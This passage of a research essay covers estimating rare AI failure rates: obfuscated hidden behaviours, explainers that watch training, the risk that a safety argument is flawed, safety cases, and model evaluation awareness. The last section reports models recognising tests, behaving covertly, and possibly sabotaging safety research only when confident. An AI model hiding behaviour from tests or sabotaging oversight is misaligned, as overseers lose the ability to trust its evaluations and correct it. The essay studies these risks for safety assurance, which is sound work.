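Even if the no-coincidence conjecture is true, it implies only that the advice exists. Cryptography gives reason to think that finding it may be impossible in practice. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that no efficient observer can tell which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour it came from. An Alignment Research Center researcher notes that most cryptographers believe such scrambling is possible for any algorithm, including one implemented by a neural network.

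Suppose someone obfuscates a circuit that has P for a simple reason. Short advice still exists, namely the original circuit, the reason it has P, and the random choices used in the obfuscation. A verifier could repeat the obfuscation and check that it produces the same circuit. But someone who has only the obfuscated circuit may have no efficient way to find this advice. Dunbar and Aaronson cite work showing that, in the worst case, a model's maker can use cryptography to hide a behaviour so well that no efficient inspection would find it.

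The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a related possibility, in which a model produces the same result by two different mechanisms that nobody can efficiently tell apart. Number theory has a mild example. Fermat's test for whether n is prime takes a number that shares no factor with n, raises it to the power n − 1, and checks that the result leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. Primes pass, but so does 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, for a different reason. Better tests separate 561 from the primes. ARC is concerned that some mechanisms inside a model may have no such test, which it considers possible in theory.

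### What the training history could add

Ordinary training starts from random weights and uses gradient descent to adjust them to reduce the model's errors. The adjustments don't depend on the estimator that someone will later apply, and making the weights hard to analyse normally doesn't help reduce those errors. Training is therefore neither a random draw nor an adversary. In its independence from the estimator, it resembles designing a protocol without looking inside the hash function, a situation in which the random oracle assumption has worked well.

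But training selects for whatever scores well, and the ARC researcher warns that training may have optimized the weights "quite possibly to fool us". The danger is greater if developers train a model to lower the estimate itself. An insider could also plant a hidden behaviour, and a model that understood how people assess it might try to influence its own training.

Selection can mislead an estimator even when nobody intends to deceive. The Alignment Research Center imagines a training program that generates many random networks and keeps a particularly unlucky one. Suppose it generates a million networks whose failure rates follow a bell curve, and keeps the worst. That network's failure rate will be nearly five standard deviations above the average, so an estimator that treats it as a typical draw will be far too optimistic. The weights contain no short, checkable reason for the excess,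 because it came from luck and a long search, but someone who watched the search could report how the network was chosen.

ARC therefore has a version of the matching sampling principle in which a second program, the explainer, runs alongside training. The explainer receives the same random choices as the training program, takes at most a constant multiple of the training program's time, and builds up the explanation as the weights change. If explaining a model took as long as training it, the total cost would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

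The estimator in this scheme doesn't verify the explanation, so the estimate is only as reliable as the explainer. Cherry-picking becomes possible again if a developer can tamper with the explainer, or run several and keep the most favourable result. To avoid relying on the explainer, ARC would allow the estimator extra time proportional to the number of weights, or a billion times as much for a model with a billion weights, but it doesn't expect this to be practical. The ARC researcher believes that watching training is necessary for an estimate that can withstand an adversary, but nobody has shown that it is enough.

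## From a heuristic estimate to a claim about risk

A heuristic estimate of a failure rate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The risk of actually running the system also includes whatever could happen if the argument has a flaw. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that covers both possibilities. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

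P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given that". A scientific report on a risk supplies only P(X | A). Suppose it puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument has a flaw. If the chance of a catastrophe would then also be one in a thousand, the second term is one in a million. The risk is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

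Uncertainty about an argument could lower an estimate of risk as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this, but point out that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. The same uncertainty would barely change a moderate estimate, such as 10 per cent.

### Three conditions with a common cause

The program in the Alignment Research Center's example flags a catastrophe with probability 10⁻¹⁸ if its three conditions, each of probability 10⁻⁶, are independent. Now suppose that the analyst has only presumed independence, and that there is a 1 per cent chance of an overlooked common cause that makes all three conditions occur together every time. With the common cause, the probability of a flag is 10⁻⁶. The overall risk is

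0.99 × 10⁻¹⁸ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁸,

which is ten billion times the argument's own figure.

| Chance of a common cause | Risk per request | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.01% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01% |
| 1% | 10⁻⁸ | 1% |
| 10% | 10⁻⁷ | 10% |

The last column equals the first wherever a common cause is possible, because a flaw in the argument affects every request at once. A billion requests would produce about a thousand catastrophes if the common cause is present, and almost certainly none if it is absent. The risk of 10⁻⁸ is an average of these two cases, so nobody would observe it as a failure rate.

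Refining the calculation does almost nothing to reduce this risk. Adding a fourth condition would lower the argument's figure to 10⁻²⁴, but if the common cause triggers that condition too, the risk stays at 10⁻⁸. The first term would matter only if the chance of a common cause were around one in a trillion or less. Lowering this chance from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent reduces the risk a hundredfold. A partial proof can help even more. If someone proves that the third condition is independent of the other two, then at worst the first two always coincide. The probability of a flag is then 10⁻¹², and a 1 per cent chance of that contributes only 10⁻¹⁴.

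Testing also helps. In three million runs, a complete common cause would produce three flags on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5 per cent. A clean result would therefore lower the chance of such a cause from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, and the risk to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. But a weaker cause, which makes the conditions coincide on one input in a billion, would almost certainly produce no flags in the same tests.

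More generally, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that gives the system a failure rate of p. After N clean tests, the remaining risk is about 0.01 × p × e^(−pN). This is largest when p is 1/N, at about 0.0037/N, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ for three million tests. By the 3/N rule, the tests alone could not rule out a failure rate of one in a million. Adding an argument that is 99 per cent likely to be sound lowers that figure by a factor of several hundred, not the factor of a trillion that 10⁻¹⁸ would imply.

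### Where the chance of a flaw could come from

The 1 per cent figure was only an assumption. Ord and colleagues look for evidence in how often journals retract papers. In a large database of biomedical research, about 6 in 100,000 papers were retracted, but by one statistical model's estimate the rate would be between 0.1 and 1 per cent if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

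Counting the steps in an argument gives another rough estimate of the chance that it contains an error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, physicists considered whether it could create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same matter. One influential analysis put the probability below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. The analysis needed around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere.

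The safety argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected analysis put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, and P(X | not A) may be far below 1. However, the correction relies on further assumptions that could also be wrong.

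Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws in an argument into errors of theory, of modelling and of calculation. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the relevant physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A computer could check the calculation in a heuristic argument about a neural network, but that check would not reveal a missing dependence, which would be an error of modelling.

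These sources suggest that a chance of 0.1 or 1 per cent is more realistic than one in a trillion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal study, notes that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing the safety of particle collisions. No record of past arguments could support that much confidence in a new one. But retracted medical papers and nuclear tests are also weak evidence of how often presuming independence leads to a wrong answer.

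### The record in number theory

Number theory seems a better place to look. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues expected to find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 per cent of the unsolved problems that Wikipedia lists in the field, and they thought an expert could probably raise that to more than 90 per cent. Cramér's random model supports about 30 per cent of the conjectures, and counting arguments like the one for Fermat's equation support about 6 per cent.

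The problems are unsolved, so nobody knows how many of the arguments lead to the right answer, and the estimate is not a success rate. It would be the same whether all the conjectures were true or a third of them were false. The local-global conjecture about circle packings had a convincing argument behind it and would have counted towards the total in 2022, but mathematicians refuted it a year later.

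The judges also knew which answer to expect, a bias that Christiano and colleagues themselves warn about. Famous conjectures are not a fair sample either, because a conjecture usually becomes famous after surviving attempts to refute it, and people often believed it because of a heuristic argument. A list of well-known failures would have the opposite bias, since mathematicians remember the surprises.

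Families of problems with known answers give a fairer record of how often heuristic arguments fail. For the equations a³ + b³ = kc³, the counting argument predicts a solution for every k and is wrong for at least 32 per cent of them. The prediction for circle packings is wrong for at least 12 of the 14 types. These rates are far above 1 per cent, but both families have unusual algebraic structure, which is partly why mathematicians study them. The rates therefore show that the chance of a flaw can be high in a particular family, but not how high it is in general.

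A fair scoring would need several things that the Wikipedia sample lacked:

- Someone picks the questions by a fixed rule and includes statements that are false.
- The people constructing the arguments don't know the answers, and they commit to a probability before anyone reveals them.
- They report every argument they tried, including those that gave an inconvenient result.
- A proof or a complete calculation settles every question.
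- The questions resemble the claim about safety. Success with averages would be weak evidence about extremes.

It would also need many questions. The 3/N rule applies to arguments as well as to tests, so 300 correct answers in a row would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of flaws is below about 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 per cent would take 30,000.

Christiano and colleagues planned to keep a large private set of test problems for heuristic estimators, each pairing a quantity with an estimate that mathematicians would be surprised to see revised. A good estimator would have to stay close to that estimate even when given misleading arguments. Such a test measures how well an estimator agrees with accepted arguments rather than how accurate it is. If the set had included the local-global conjecture in 2022, an estimator that correctly doubted the conjecture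 would have scored worse for it.

Ord and colleagues recommend comparing an argument's predictions with smaller, more common accidents. For a neural network, this could mean checking the estimates for failures frequent enough to count before relying on the same method for rarer ones. This would expose some flaws, but two assumptions about the tail of a distribution can lead to the same estimates for failures common enough to test and enormously different estimates for rarer ones.

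### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

One could require that an estimator's errors have no pattern the estimator could have corrected, instead of relying on an outside record. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) calls this the principle of unpredictable errors. For example, someone who can tell that new information will probably raise their estimate should raise it now.

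Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any digit is calculated, a reasonable guess for each is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate for the total is 90. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The next digit is 4, which brings it back to 90, and after all 20 digits it reaches the true value of 78. At each step, no one could have predicted whether the next digit would raise or lower the estimate.

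The paper writes G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π. The first formal version of the principle, iterated estimation, says that if Π′ is part of Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In other words, an estimator that has seen only some of the arguments should expect its estimate to stay the same, on average, when it sees the rest. A second property, error orthogonality, says that the estimator's figures for other quantities should not help it predict its error either:

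G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0,

where Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π. If this were not zero, adding some multiple of the estimate for X would improve the estimate for Y.

The principle creates a problem for the three conditions. Suppose the current estimate is 10⁻¹⁸, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the next argument will reveal a common cause and raise it to 10⁻⁶. The average of the next estimate is then about 10⁻⁸, so someone who knows about that chance should already be using 10⁻⁸. A heuristic estimator cannot include that chance, because its inputs are arguments about the quantity itself, not records of how often such arguments fail. Its user has to add the argument risk separately.

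In 2024 Christiano and colleagues also identified two difficulties with the formal properties. A program could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising questions about its own estimates and returning the required answer. The properties give little guidance on how an estimator should treat simple quantities, because even their simplest consequence involves the estimator's own code.

They therefore tried replacing the outer estimate with a true average over many problems. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − f(Y)) × X is zero. For example, let Y be 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3c₂ has the right average, and its error, 2c₁, is unrelated to its value. But it is not accurate with respect to c₁, because the average of 2c₁ × c₁ is 2. Adding 2c₁ to the estimator would make it exact.

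Being right on average is a weak requirement, since an estimator that always returned 0 would meet it here. If 1 per cent of models had a hidden common cause, an estimator could be right on average by giving every model a risk of 10⁻⁸, without identifying any of the dangerous ones.

Stronger versions are hard to achieve. One test problem was to estimate the average product of several related Gaussian quantities by combining partial calculations. Christiano and colleagues proved that finding the exact weights for an accurate linear combination is #P-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. Approximate weights are easier to find if the partial calculations do not overlap too much, but the researchers left the general case open.

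Another problem involved the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, one chooses an entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products for every possible choice. Presuming independence in different ways gives one estimate from the row totals, one from the column totals and one from the total of the whole table. For a 3 × 3 table with a single 1 and eight zeros, the permanent and the row and column estimates are all 0, but the whole-table estimate is slightly positive. The accurate way to combine the three estimates subtracts a multiple of the whole-table estimate, so it gives a negative answer here even though the table has no negative entries.

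A more natural combination multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the third estimate. It correctly gives 0 here, but it fails the accuracy conditions. Christiano and colleagues concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed and left open how to formalise the principle.

### How safety cases treat doubt

Engineers in other industries already have procedures for judging arguments that might be wrong. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

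*Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out a method that treats an informal argument as an approximation to a deductive proof and records each reason for doubting it as a "defeater". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to an AI system that might help people carry out cyberattacks. A claim with a defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, until someone resolves the defeater or formally accepts it as a residual doubt. A heuristic estimator always returns a number, but by this standard an estimate that rests on an unproved presumption of independence would be unsupported until a reviewer had investigated the doubt or accepted the risk.

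Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate how confident someone should be in the whole argument. One part is the claim that a company could detect a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take its system offline within seven days. This depends on seven components, including the claims that monitoring detects the attack within a day and that the shutdown takes no more than a day. For 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion, each component needs about 99.3 per cent confidence, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They expect this to be extremely difficult, and the full safety case has many more parts.

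Multiplying the seven figures again assumes independence, but here the error is probably on the cautious side. All seven components have to hold, and if the same staff and budget make them succeed or fail together, the chance that they all hold is higher than the product. In the three-condition example, a shared cause instead raises the chance of a catastrophe above the product, because a catastrophe needs all three conditions.

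A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the risk if it would fail for different reasons. If two independent arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01 per cent. If a tenth of the flaws in the first would also undermine the second, that chance rises to about 0.1 per cent. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study of the Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments in this way. The study argued that any black holes would evaporate, that those that did not evaporate would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that neutral, stable ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

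Some practitioners avoid probabilities altogether. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that counts resolved doubts, so 8|10 means reviewers have resolved eight of the ten doubts they identified. The score does not define how much confidence each resolved doubt should add, and it cannot include a common cause that nobody has thought of.

To find such doubts, Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing reviewers to attack the argument, including some from outside the company. They warn that developers building a safety case want to reach a particular conclusion. In one case, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch.

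Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK government's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. This does not settle whether any of the three would accept a heuristic estimate as evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists quantitative risk models and mechanistic explanations among the types of evidence a safety case can contain, so such an estimate would fit the format. But Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines on how developers of advanced AI should assess confidence, so a company that submitted an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ would also have to justify how much confidence it deserved.

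Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases focus on the finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because test flights don't crash. An explanation built during training, as ARC proposes, would provide some evidence from the development stage.

### When a model recognises a test

For now, test results are the main evidence in safety cases across the industry, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). But a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, which would weaken this evidence. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5,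 and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family scored highest.

These scores measure whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they recognise them unprompted or act on that recognition. The scores also depend on details of the experiment, such as which model wrote the transcripts. This accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like real-use transcripts seemed, and every judge found Claude's the most like real use.

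Evidence is mixed on how much a model's written reasoning about being tested affects its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which adding or removing such reasoning changed how often a model acted covertly. In another study, of open-weight reasoning models, similar changes had at most a small effect on the answers. Written reasoning is also an incomplete guide to whether a model recognises a test, because the model may not mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

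A model that misbehaved only when it was nearly certain that a situation was real would rarely do so in tests, so tests could miss the problem even if the model often mistook real requests for tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They confirmed no cases, but the models could distinguish tests from real use. UK AISI adds that its current methods might not catch a sophisticated model that attempted sabotage only when confident of success.

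The formula from Ord and colleagues also applies to tests, where A now means that the model behaves the same way in real use as in tests. Suppose three million clean tests suggest a failure rate below one in a million, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the model recognises tests and fails once in a thousand real requests. The risk is then about one in ten thousand, and running more tests of the same kind would not lower it.

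A heuristic estimate is calculated from the weights, so the model has no test to recognise, and the estimate can fail for different reasons than tests do. Suppose the tests have a 10 per cent chance of being misleading and the heuristic argument has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed. If these failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.1 per cent. They may not be independent, because a model that hides its behaviour during tests could do so through the kind of structure that a presumption of independence overlooks. If the tests are misleading in half of the cases where the argument is flawed, the chance of both failures rises to 0.5 per cent.
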